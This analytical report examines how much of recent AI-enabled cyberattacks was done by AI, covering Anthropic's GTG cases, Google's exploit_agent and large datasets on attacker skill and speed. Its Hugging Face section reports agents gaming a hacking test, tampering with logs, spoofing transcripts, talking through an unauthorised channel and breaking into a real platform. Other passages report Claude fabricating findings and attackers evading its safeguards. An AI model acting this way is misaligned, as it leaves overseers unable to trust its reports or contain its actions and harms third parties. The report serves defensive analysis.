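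The figure could also refer to decisions. If four to six human decisions made up 10 to 20 percent of the total, there would have been 20 to 60 consequential decisions per target. That is plausible, but Anthropic didn't publish a total to compare it with. Requests are a less likely unit, because even six approvals among a thousand requests would be only 0.6 percent. Finally, investigators may have estimated a round number after reading the logs, in which case there is no exact calculation to recover.

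The timings can't show how much faster AI made the campaign, because there is no human baseline to compare them with. Anthropic wrote only that the same work would have taken a human team "vast amounts of time".

### What people decided and what they had to check

According to Anthropic, the operators kept four kinds of decision for themselves:

- which organisations to target
- whether to move from reconnaissance to exploiting a weakness
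- whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, especially into sensitive systems
- what data to take and keep

These decisions set the purpose of the campaign and much of its risk. Klein told CyberScoop that after Claude listed a target's systems, it did not go on to the next step until a person had reviewed the list. Anthropic's full report, however, describes the scaffold as progressing autonomously from reconnaissance to exfiltration. The two descriptions are compatible only if "autonomously" means that Claude did the work within each phase while people controlled the move between phases.

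*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later account from Anthropic, says that a person directed the final extraction. In this step, one of the most important, the data left the victim's network for the attackers' own machine. But in the 2025 database example, Anthropic had listed the download among Claude's autonomous actions, with a person approving what to extract at the end. The accounts may describe different intrusions, or they may describe the same kind of event, in which a person gave the order and Claude used its tools to carry it out.

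That step would be Claude's if we counted actions, but the operator's if we counted decisions. Moving this one step to the human side of the database example raises the human share from 18 to 27 percent. Guru and colleagues interpreted the human role as a sign that the operator had kept control of consequential decisions and delegated the rest.

The operators also had to deal with Claude frequently overstating its findings and sometimes fabricating them. Claude reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Graham testified that operators had to spend more time validating the results, which limited the campaign's effectiveness. Irregular likewise concluded that this checking slowed the attackers.

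It is unclear whether Anthropic's human times include all this checking. Both examples list a review of Claude's findings, but a few minutes is enough to read a summary and probably not enough to test every claim in it. If an operator had to check 40 findings and spent a minute on each, human time in the longest version of the first example would rise from 10 to 50 minutes, and the human share from 4 to 17 percent. Checking alone could therefore explain the gap between the timings and the stated figure.

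The case for counting checking as human effort is strong, because the attackers could not have relied on Claude's results without it. Most of this checking should not go into the baseline, though, because experts working without AI would not have to weed out credentials that a model had hallucinated. If Claude tested some of the credentials itself, that part of the checking was AI work.

Separate figures for checking and approvals would be useful because the two could decline for different reasons. Operators who accept the risk can remove an approval point by changing the scaffold, but they can't safely stop checking the model's reports until those reports become reliable. A campaign where people spend most of their time checking may therefore need far less human work after the next model release, even if operators still want to choose every target.

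### The dispute over the figure

Many security researchers objected that Anthropic had published too little evidence. CyberScoop quoted Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complaining that the report had "no indicators of compromise", which are technical traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made "bold, speculative claims" without verifiable evidence. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a researcher who goes by djnn, who listed other things that such reports normally contain, including the attackers' tools and a catalogue of their techniques. Murray (2025) reported in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that many in the industry found AI's actual role unclear.

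Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements. Graham later testified that the recipients included other leading AI developers. In June 2026, Anthropic published more detail about the campaign in a study of 832 banned accounts. Guru and colleagues matched GTG-1002's activity to 30 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, across 13 of the catalogue's 14 categories of attacker goals, and described how Claude had moved through one victim's cloud systems. This answers part of djnn's complaint, but the information still comes from Anthropic, and the account of the campaign contains no breakdown of human and AI work.

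Indicators of compromise would not have shown the human share anyway. They could help a victim confirm that GTG-1002 had been in its network, but an internet address does not show who made a decision or how long a person spent on it. In a post quoted by CyberScoop, Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked which tasks AI had really sped up compared with standard tools, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the results were. That information would be more useful here, but Anthropic has provided only part of it, and not in enough detail for anyone else to calculate a share.

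Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. He asked why the models would give attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time when other users got flattery, refusals and nonsense.

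In asking this question, Tentler treats 90 percent as a success rate, but Anthropic's figure was Claude's share of the work. Claude could do 90 percent of the work and still fail against most of the targets, which is roughly what Anthropic described. The attackers ran into the same unreliability as Tentler, but they had people checking the results and could tolerate some failures. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, argues that an error-prone assistant is still worthwhile for groups with many possible victims, though much riskier against a single well-guarded target.

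Later events have also weakened the argument that AI could not carry out such attacks. For example, Unit 42, a security research team, found a campaign in which a different model, DeepSeek, surveyed targets and started attacks by itself, although the confirmed results came from manual work. Such evidence makes the claim more plausible, but it does not show that 80 to 90 percent was the right figure for September 2025.

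A third objection is that older automation could have done much of the same work. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* quotes Beaumont as saying that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, thought the operation looked more like "advanced automation" than true autonomy and that existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that existing software already let AI agents operate more than 150 security tools, though it still needed a great deal of human expertise.

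Uren replies that the innovation was the scaffold rather than the tools, and that it left people with what he calls management-level decisions. Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security company Sophos, similarly inferred in TechRadar that the agent had replaced the person who would normally run the existing tools, so defenders faced nothing new but had much less time to respond. Guru and colleagues add that Claude adapted to unexpected systems, which a fixed script would struggle to do.

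Mitrokotsa's objection is stronger against claims about uplift than against the human share. Even if scripts could have done the same work, AI may still have done 80 to 90 percent of it in this campaign. But uplift should be measured against a team that already uses good scripts, and neither Graham nor Klein said what tools their imaginary ten people would have. If ordinary automation would have let five people do the job, the operator's share of replaced labour would be 20 percent instead of 10, and AI would have saved half as many people or fewer.

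Others suspected Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online. Anthropic has an interest in the story, since it used the report to argue that defenders should adopt AI. The BBC noted that security companies also have a commercial reason to say that hackers are using AI.

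However, Anthropic also disclosed some unflattering facts in the report: attackers had got around Claude's safeguards, Claude had invented results, and most of the intrusions had failed. Graham repeated the main figure under oath, where lying could have serious consequences. LeCun also worked for a company that released open models and had its own interest in how governments regulated them.

Anthropic could make the percentage easier to verify without naming victims or exposing techniques. It could publish its counting rule and let an independent evaluator apply it to the logs. The evaluator could then report time, tasks and decisions separately, and estimate how much human work is missing from the logs.

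## Attacks reported in 2026

Ten months after disclosing the espionage campaign, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes several more cases involving attackers with different aims and backgrounds. The company disrupted these operations between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models.

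Anthropic did not estimate a percentage for AI's contribution this time. The closest it came was saying that AI agents had done nearly all of the work in one theft. It also cautioned that it had picked its most notable and novel cases, so they show what some attackers have achieved but not how often others do the same.

### Five attackers and what they delegated

Anthropic labels attackers who abuse AI "GTG", for Generative Threat Group, followed by a number. GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Other agents set up and sent phishing emails, which trick people into giving up access. The operator stepped in mainly to revise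 the agents' instructions, although a person still made each targeting decision.

GTG-50014 covers several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it unless the victim pays. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for access keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The operators often gave Claude a general goal and let it explore the victim's systems, write scripts and keep trying until it had finished. Anthropic thought that many operators did not understand those systems themselves.

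GTG-10007 is a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who targeted roughly fifty organisations. Some of their agents searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock. Thirteen other agents collected publicly available material, such as US military web pages, on a fixed schedule. The operators were more directly involved in intrusions, which focused on victims in China.

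GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking criminal actor that moved from hotel booking platforms to the AI industry. It wrote a file defining the scope of each attack and then sent agents to look for weaknesses. It also ran a separate system that found and exploited flaws without supervision. The actor tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

GTG-50029 was one French-speaking hacktivist, meaning someone who hacks for political reasons. The campaign targeted European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and ran for a month on AI access keys stolen from other customers. The hacktivist also built a search engine that let visitors look up private information about people affiliated with a political movement.

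The table compares the five cases. An empty cell means that Anthropic reported nothing specific.

| Case | What people decided | What AI did without step-by-step direction | Reported durations | Operator background | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Each target; changes to the agents' instructions | Rebuilt detected malware; renewed stolen access on a schedule | Several days to analyse a stolen drone vision system | Methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage | Mail taken from at least 8 organisations; over 300,000 national identity records stolen |
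| GTG-50014 | General goals | Explored networks; wrote and ran scripts | About 3 hours from one stolen key to full control of a victim's cloud systems; about 34 hours to collect access tokens for over 40 companies | Suspected affiliates of an established extortion collective | Over a terabyte taken from one company; about 200 customers of another affected |
| GTG-10007 | Direction of hands-on intrusions | Searched for flaws; scanned networks; collected documents | | Two undergraduates, one with a security internship; others unknown | About 50 organisations targeted; access or data obtained from at least 3 |
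| GTG-50020 | Scope of each attack | Tested for flaws and exploited them | About 30 AI companies attacked in about 4 days | Earlier intrusions at hotel booking and financial technology platforms | About 26 GB taken from one victim; no access to the unreleased model |
| GTG-50029 | Which tasks to give the agents | Did reconnaissance; reviewed code; checked findings | One month on stolen access keys | | 42 targets tracked; access to at least 14; an estimated 12 to 26 GB of databases taken |

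### Human share, speed and skill in the five cases

Anthropic published no totals for hours, actions or decisions, so nobody outside the company can calculate the human share of effort in any of these cases. It did place them on a rough scale of autonomy. GTG-20006 is in the middle because a person chose every target. GTG-50014, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 are near the top because their agents worked against several victims in parallel for hours or days with little supervision.

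Human involvement varied a lot within each case, which a single position on that scale doesn't show. For example, GTG-20006 also had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access and copied files with nobody involved. GTG-50020 ran its closely scoped attacks alongside the unsupervised system.

Anthropic cautions that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as selecting targets, reviewing results and making money from them. That seems right in general, but "selecting targets" can mean different things. GTG-20006's operators picked particular ministries and manufacturers. The affiliate who searched 1.8 million apps chose a search method, and the victims were whichever companies had left usable keys in their code. GTG-10007's scanning agents themselves added what they found to the next scan's target list.

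The way an operator approves targets affects any count of decisions. A person who approves 50 targets one at a time makes 50 decisions, but would make only one by approving a rule that produces the same 50 targets. The human share of decisions would be much lower with the rule, although the operator may have had nearly as much control over who became a victim.

The reported durations are hard to compare because each starts at a different point. The three-hour takeover began with a stolen key, so the three hours exclude the time someone spent finding that key. GTG-50020's campaign averaged roughly one company every three hours, but the attacker was repeating, with small changes, a method that had already worked. The first success may have taken far longer than the next thirty attempts.

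None of the reported durations comes with a baseline. Anthropic reports that one breach took "only hours", for example, but doesn't say how long a similar breach used to take. The ShinyHunters collective would be a good place to look for a baseline, because it was already known for large thefts. An investigator with records of its earlier intrusions could compare the time from first access to bulk theft before and after its affiliates adopted AI.

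Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", but its details about the operators only partly support this. The two undergraduates were studying computer and communication engineering. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another, QiAnXin. They were not novices, though they may have been inexperienced by the standards of a spy service.

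The evidence of the extortionists' skill is mixed. One exposed their own server's address and several of their access keys, which a careful professional would have avoided. Another claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies they were extorting. If that is true, either the operator could already find flaws worth paying for or AI supplied the skill they lacked. Anthropic reported the hacktivist's language and motives but not their experience.

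The cases are better evidence that AI reduces the number of people an attack needs than that it reduces the skill needed. One person kept track of 42 targets, got into at least a third of them and built a large search platform during the same period. But an expert using AI could have done this, so the case doesn't show that a beginner could. Selection makes the problem worse, because a beginner who asked Claude for help and failed would not appear among Anthropic's most notable cases.

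### How Anthropic assesses uplift

Anthropic defines uplift as the boost AI gives to an attacker's capability, or how much more harm the attack caused than it would have without AI. The two measures can differ considerably. GTG-50020 attacked thirty AI companies but did not get the model it wanted, so AI may have added a lot to what the group could attempt and much less to what it achieved.

The company assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth. Speed corresponds to campaign compression. Scale is how many victims an attacker can handle, which is a form of throughput uplift. Depth is closer to capability uplift. It appears to mean how far an attacker can get into a victim's systems and data, including unfamiliar systems that would normally require a specialist.

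This division is useful because an attacker can gain in one respect and not the others. However, measuring each part still requires a comparison with the same attacker working without AI. Anthropic made that comparison only in general terms, writing that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. It did not estimate how many, or compare any group's performance with that group's past performance.

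How much that matters depends on the attacker. A state espionage service can presumably hire programmers, so AI may have saved GTG-20006 staff time on a campaign it could have run anyway. The clearest potential gain for such a group is speed. Defenders used to slow attackers down each time they learned to detect a tool, because the attackers then had to build another. If agents can do the rebuilding, that delay largely disappears. But Anthropic qualified this point with "at least in theory" and did not report how long a rebuild takes with or without AI.

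The hacktivist may have gained the most from AI, since this person worked alone and had no staff to help. The hacktivist's baseline is also the least certain, because Anthropic reported nothing about what this person had done before.

Some of the uplift also came from publicly available attack frameworks such as PentAGI, which GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 used. These frameworks supply much of the scaffold that GTG-1002's operators had to build themselves. An attacker could connect one to a different model, so Claude made less difference than AI as a whole did, unless no other model would have worked nearly as well.

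Anthropic found that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, similarly said in November that attackers were mostly exploiting known weaknesses that nobody had fixed, but with greater speed and scale (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Both accounts suggest that attackers have so far gained more in speed and scale than in new kinds of attack.

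Two exceptions involved new flaws, even if the general methods for exploiting them were familiar. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs websites, and the attack worked against at least four sites. GTG-10007 found several unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. Finding such flaws previously required scarce expertise.

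### Autonomy and harm

Anthropic also cautions that more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful. Several of the most serious compromises in its report came from operations in which a person directed every step. Anthropic did not identify those operations, but parts of GTG-20006's campaign fit that description. A person made the targeting decisions, and the group stole government mail, identity records and military drone technology.

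GTG-10007's collection agents ran on a schedule with no human in the loop, but they gathered material that anyone could read and did little direct damage to the websites they visited. The attacks by GTG-50014's agents were also unsupervised but did serious harm, so greater autonomy does not simply mean less harm.

A person can direct every step of an attack while the agent sends nearly all the commands, so even a very low human share of actions does not rule out close human control.

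Which intrusions were "most serious" is a judgement. Anthropic rates influence operations, such as networks of fake news sites, on a six-category scale of how widely the material spreads, but it applied no comparable scale to the intrusions. Ranking them would require comparing, for instance, a terabyte of commercial data with the mailboxes of a few drone manufacturers, and the amount of data would be a poor guide to seriousness.

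Anthropic argues that autonomy lowers the cost of an attack while leaving the possible payoff largely unchanged, which makes less valuable targets worth attacking. Suppose an intrusion costs $2,000 in labour and one victim in ten pays $15,000. The expected income is $1,500, which is less than the cost, so a criminal would leave such targets alone. If AI cuts the labour cost to $200 and nothing else changes, each attack has an expected profit of $1,300. There will probably be many more victims, even though the harm to each one is the same as before.

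Autonomy can also expose the attacker. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports Google's finding that frameworks running without restrictions leave a noisy trail, which currently makes them easier to detect. That may not matter to a criminal who needs a few successes among hundreds of attempts, but a spy who wants to stay in one network for a year has more reason to keep a person in charge.

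### Google's two cases

In September 2026, Google reported a six-hour theft of login details in which the attacker used AI agents to plan, build and run the campaign. CyberInsider dates the intrusion to the second quarter of 2026. Google drew on investigations by Mandiant, its incident response unit, and on its own tracking of attackers, so its evidence was not limited to what people had typed into a Google model.

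It is unclear when the six hours began. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the agents also broke into the cloud system from which the campaign ran, apparently within the six hours. CyberInsider reports that the attacker compromised the cloud system and assembled the agents and their instructions, but does not indicate how long the first break-in took.

The difference could be large. Suppose that planning, building and running the campaign would have taken 60 hours without AI. Doing it in 6 hours with AI gives a compression of 10. If the attacker had also spent 60 hours getting into the cloud system without help from AI, the whole campaign would have taken 66 hours instead of 120, a compression of 1.8.

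Google's November case is about autonomy more than speed. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026), published by Google Threat Intelligence Group on 16 November, describes exploit_agent, a system that researchers found on an exposed server. According to Riley, the system monitored security updates to popular web software, identified the flaws they fixed, and automatically attacked computers that had not yet installed them.

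Otto describes this as an attack that AI ran from end to end, but in the sentence he quotes, Google said only that attackers had used such tools to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop", which leaves out the later stages of an intrusion. The server held scripts for some of those stages, along with data from victims. The published descriptions don't establish whether agents or people ran the scripts.

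The phrase "without a human in the loop" also leaves out the work people did beforehand. Someone built or adapted the system, obtained access to several language models and connected it to them. Someone probably also chose what to target, since the victims' data suggested a particular interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. The configuration file contained a note in Russian to enter access keys "right here, not in the chat". That sounds like advice to another person, so one person may have written the system for someone else to run, but an AI coding assistant could also have left the note for its user.

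If people did nothing during the intrusions, the human share of replaced labour is the set-up time divided by the time an expert would have needed for all the intrusions. If the set-up took 200 hours and an expert would have needed 40 hours per intrusion, the human share would be 100 percent after 5 intrusions and 5 percent after 100. Matthews reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, so even a good estimate of the set-up time would not be enough to calculate the share.

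It is also uncertain whether exploit_agent marked a sudden change. Riley writes that two months earlier Google had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets. SecurityBrief Asia reports more narrowly that Google had not seen fully autonomous pipelines that exploited zero-days, meaning flaws unknown to the software's maker. According to its published description, exploit_agent worked from flaws that vendors had already fixed. It would therefore be the kind of pipeline Riley describes, but not the kind SecurityBrief Asia describes.

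Other attackers in Google's November report automated only part of the work. One used the CAIRN framework during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Between late August and early October, another used a customised version of PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses. Riley says such frameworks automate individual steps of an intrusion.

Defenders may learn more from the time between a flaw's disclosure and an attack than from the label. Riley reports that attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print management software in late August, before the company knew of them. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used language models to produce working exploits. Three days after that, attackers began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, probably using exploits written with AI's help. A company that waited a week to install the update would have been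 too late, whether or not a person had approved each attack.

### Evidence from outside the AI companies

Most of the figures for Anthropic's cases come from Anthropic itself, whose model the attackers used. Outside investigators can sometimes check that an attack took place. For example, Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on a method that GTG-20006 used to deliver malware through hotel Wi-Fi. But knowing how the malware reached its victims does not establish how much of the campaign AI carried out.

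Other investigators have found attackers' working files on servers that were open to the internet. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, describes three exposed directories that its researchers found between 9 and 13 July. The files showed an agent surveying the ministry's network on its own. Hunt.io notified Thailand's national cybersecurity authorities, who acknowledged receipt the same day, but this does not show that they had confirmed the agent's role.

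CloudSEK, another security company, obtained an operator's complete home directory in the same way. It concluded that a group of agents ran entire intrusions unattended and stole passwords and cryptocurrency keys. "Unattended" here describes only the intrusions, since the operator assigned the agents' tasks over Telegram, a messaging service, and received the proceeds.

These investigators can see things an AI company can't, such as tools from several developers running side by side. Cybersecurity Dive reports that one espionage group with links to China used software that let it send requests to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. This is a real case of the problem Irregular warned about, where no single provider sees all of an attacker's work.

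Outside investigators also lack some of the evidence. Unit 42 found signs that one attacker had used Codex to develop exploits, but could not verify it because the attacker had limited the storage of responses. In such cases, investigators may credit a person with work that AI did. AI companies are likely to make the opposite mistake, because they miss the work that operators do without the model. If both studied the same attack, the outside investigator's estimate might therefore be an upper bound on the human share, and the AI company's a lower bound.

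Cases from exposed servers are also a skewed sample. An operator who leaves a home directory open to the internet is probably less careful than average, as is whoever ran exploit_agent. Such cases may make AI-assisted attackers look less skilled than they are.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face with no human attacker directing them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises.

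The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises how they developed a universal way to cheat on it within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. Each agent ran in a separate sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, but about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

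noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of them joined the attack. As far as the investigators could reconstruct, the agents wanted to understand how the scoring system worked.

By most measures, the human share of this attack was close to zero. No person chose Hugging Face as a target, approved the break-in or sent the commands. OpenAI's staff built and ran the test, and counting those hours as set-up would raise the human share of labour. But the staff were measuring the agents' ability, not preparing an attack on Hugging Face, so counting their work like that of a criminal who builds a scaffold would tell us little about how much labour an attacker needs.

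Uplift and required operator skill are undefined for this attack because no human directed it. The lack of a skilled operator doesn't mean a novice could have used the same agents to steal something specific. The agents were pursuing information about a test, and a criminal would have had to make them pursue money or particular files instead.

The incident is still strong evidence of what agents can do, because the platform they entered was real. Estimating uplift from it would require assumptions about a hypothetical attacker, including how many agents they could afford, which safeguards applied and how well they could steer the agents. A lone hacktivist with a few stolen access keys might achieve much less with the same model than 1,200 agents working together did.

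OpenAI defined the incident as lasting seven days, from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues examined an eighteen-day period that began on 26 June. Neither period can be converted into a compression figure, because nobody has estimated how long a human team would have taken.

According to noze, 7 percent of the agent transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. A share of actions or decisions calculated directly from such logs could therefore include events that never happened. The investigators had to consider whether the AI's account of its own work was genuine, and also whether the logs left out human work, which is the usual concern in criminal cases.

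In this case, unlike Anthropic's and Google's, outsiders could examine the AI developer's own records. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the report. But in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, a commenter objected that OpenAI had set extremely restrictive terms. The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after an accident, required by law if companies would not agree.

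## What large datasets show about skill and speed

Datasets covering hundreds of attackers or intrusions might show whether attackers in general now need less skill or work faster, which individual cases can't show. None of these datasets is a random sample, however. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts is the most relevant to skill. Most of the evidence on speed comes from security companies that respond to break-ins or count the software flaws attackers use.

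### How Anthropic scored the accounts

Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and banned them for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned others in the same period, but Guru and colleagues kept only the accounts with enough detail to classify. They summarised what each account had done, extracted the attack techniques from the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, which gave them 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

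They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up three parts:

- Threat, worth up to 35 points, reflects how clear the user's malicious intent was, their technical sophistication, their attempts to avoid detection and any other intelligence about them.
- Vulnerability, also worth up to 35, reflects how far the model could enable the harm the user wanted and how the user reached the model. Direct programming access and agentic tools such as Claude Code score highest because they can automate actions.
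- Impact, worth up to 30, reflects the actual or potential consequences of AI's involvement.

Traditional risk formulas multiply these three quantities, so a zero for any one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they wanted to flag accounts that deserve attention even when one part is missing. For example, someone who has built working malware but has no known victim might get 30, 30 and 0 points, for a total of 60 instead of 0. They acknowledge that, as a result, the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

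The score does not measure uplift either, because it doesn't account for what the user could have done without Claude. An expert gets more points for sophistication than a novice who makes the same request, although the novice probably gains more from the answer. Guru and colleagues' data show only that an attacker's skill is a weak predictor of the other things they scored, but they describe it as a weak predictor of how much uplift a model might provide.

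### Skill and risk among the banned accounts

Technical sophistication correlates with the rest of the risk score at r = 0.28, and the number of techniques an account used correlates with the score at r = 0.27, so each accounts for only 7 or 8 percent of the variation in risk. Guru and colleagues excluded sophistication from the score when calculating the first correlation, to avoid partly correlating it with itself. The least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic, which concludes that AI can now do technical work for less sophisticated attackers.

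That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on how well the study measured skill. Claude graded each user's sophistication from their prompts and use of tools. The grade combines the user's skill with the expertise the activity required, whether the tools were custom-made, and the depth of the capabilities involved. It could therefore be too high for a novice who pastes in an expert's instructions, or too low for an expert who types short, careless requests.

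Random grading errors would make the correlation look weaker than it is. If only half the variation in the grades reflected real differences in skill, the true correlation would be 0.28 / √0.5, or about 0.40, which is still moderate, so errors of this size would not overturn the finding. But Claude may also make systematic errors, such as grading fluent English as expertise, and these could raise or lower the measured correlation.

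Another problem is that the sample contains only people Anthropic caught. Suppose 400 attackers use Claude, with 100 in each of four groups: skilled with dangerous requests, skilled with mild ones, unskilled with dangerous ones and unskilled with mild ones. Anthropic catches everyone who makes dangerous requests, plus half of the unskilled attackers with mild requests, because they are careless. In the dataset, all 100 skilled attackers made dangerous requests, compared with 100 of the 150 unskilled ones. The correlation between skill and danger is 0.41, although there was none among the original 400.

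The bias could also go the other way. If investigators kept mild cases only when the attacker was skilled enough to leave something worth classifying, the same 400 attackers would produce a negative correlation. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which kind of selection affected the 0.28 more.

The strongest marker of a high-risk account was lateral movement through a victim's network. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for this, while 560 used it to write malware. Those 54 scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues infer that the riskiest attackers stand out by using AI for hands-on work in a victim's network as well as for preparation.

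This link may come partly from how the score is calculated. Accounts score higher for depth of capability and potential harm, and an attacker who is already moving through a victim's network is likely to rate highly on both. Checking whether these 54 accounts also caused more confirmed damage would be a more independent test. More than 54 attackers may have got that far, because the others could have moved through networks by hand or with a different model.

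The study's claim about scaffolds has less statistical support. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the group's scaffold. They may well be right, but they point out that MITRE ATT&CK has no category for an AI agent linking the stages of an attack. The 13,873 coded observations therefore can't be used to test the claim, which is based on a close reading of individual cases.

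### Why more accounts scored as risky

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months of the study to 56 percent in the second six months. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a move towards more dangerous activity that did not require the attackers to become more skilled, though they accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Detection would have had to change a great deal to explain the whole increase. The sample contained about 50 riskier accounts for every 100 low-risk ones in the first half and about 128 in the second. If the attackers had not changed, Anthropic's chance of catching and classifying a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one, must have risen to about two and a half times its earlier level. That seems like a lot for one year, but it isn't impossible, especially if investigators began looking specifically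 for intrusions in progress.

Claude also changed during the year. The vulnerability part of the score depends on what the model can do, so the same person making the same request could score higher after a more capable model was released. This would be a real increase in risk, but it would not show that attackers had begun attempting more ambitious things or that less skilled people had begun to succeed at them.

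People's uses of Claude changed much less than the risk scores did. Account discovery (looking for valid accounts inside a network) rose 8.9 percent, and automated data theft rose 6.2 percent. Phishing fell 8.6 percent, and developing malware and other tools fell 12 percent. The typical Claude account used 16 techniques in both halves, and Guru and colleagues describe the concentration on early stages of an attack as stable. These shifts fit their interpretation but look too small to explain most of the jump in risk scores.

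The ratings may exaggerate the change because they count accounts above a cut-off. If many accounts were just below it in the first half, a few extra points each would move a large group into the medium category. A test of whether required operator skill fell would compare the skill of the people doing hands-on work inside networks in the first and second halves. Their success rates would still be hard to infer from this comparison, and are easier to establish in trials where everyone attempts the same task.

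### How fast intruders move once inside

Companies that respond to break-ins commonly measure an intruder's speed in two ways, both starting when the intruder first gets into a network. Breakout time runs until the intruder moves to another machine, and time to data theft runs until data leaves the victim's systems. Neither includes the time spent choosing a target or finding a way in, so neither can show how much shorter a whole campaign has become. An intruder may also spread within minutes and then spend a week looking for valuable files, so a short breakout time doesn't always mean a short time to data theft.

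Halcyon's *When the Attacker Never Sleeps* (2026), a paper from a company that sells ransomware protection, cites Unit 42 figures showing that the average time for data theft fell from nine days in 2021 to two days in 2024. In a fifth of incidents, the intruder finished within an hour. Attackers became about four and a half times faster on average before the agent-run campaigns of 2025 and 2026. Chatbots may have helped in 2023 and 2024, but the averages don't separate attacks that used AI from attacks that didn't.

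An average like this can fall even if no attacker speeds up. Suppose some thefts take an hour and the rest take ten days. If the one-hour thefts go from 10 percent of cases to 80 percent, the average falls from nine days to two, the same drop Unit 42 found. Criminals might make that switch because they have AI, or because stealing whatever is at hand has become more profitable than encrypting a whole network.

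Better defence can also make attackers look faster. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026) reports that the company's responders saw no ransomware deployed that quarter because they stepped in early enough to prevent it, although 18 percent of their cases looked like preparation for ransomware. If responders usually stop slow intruders before they finish, it is mostly the fast ones who complete their attacks and count towards the average.

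Adding more cases does not remove these problems. According to FIR Risk's *The Responder's Report* (2026), Mandiant based its 2026 review on more than 500,000 hours of incident response. Those hours cover only organisations that noticed an intrusion and called Mandiant, so the review leaves out organisations that blocked an attack automatically or never found out about it.

Faster intrusions do not necessarily mean more of them. *Ransomware attacks speed up as hackers use AI tools* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Halcyon's finding that ransomware groups used AI more widely and moved faster in the second quarter of 2026, but publicly claimed 1,988 attacks, 5.7 percent fewer than in the previous quarter. A large throughput uplift might be expected to produce more attacks, so the fall is evidence against one. The evidence is weak because groups often don't name victims who pay promptly, and one quarter's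 fall could have many causes.

### From disclosure to exploitation

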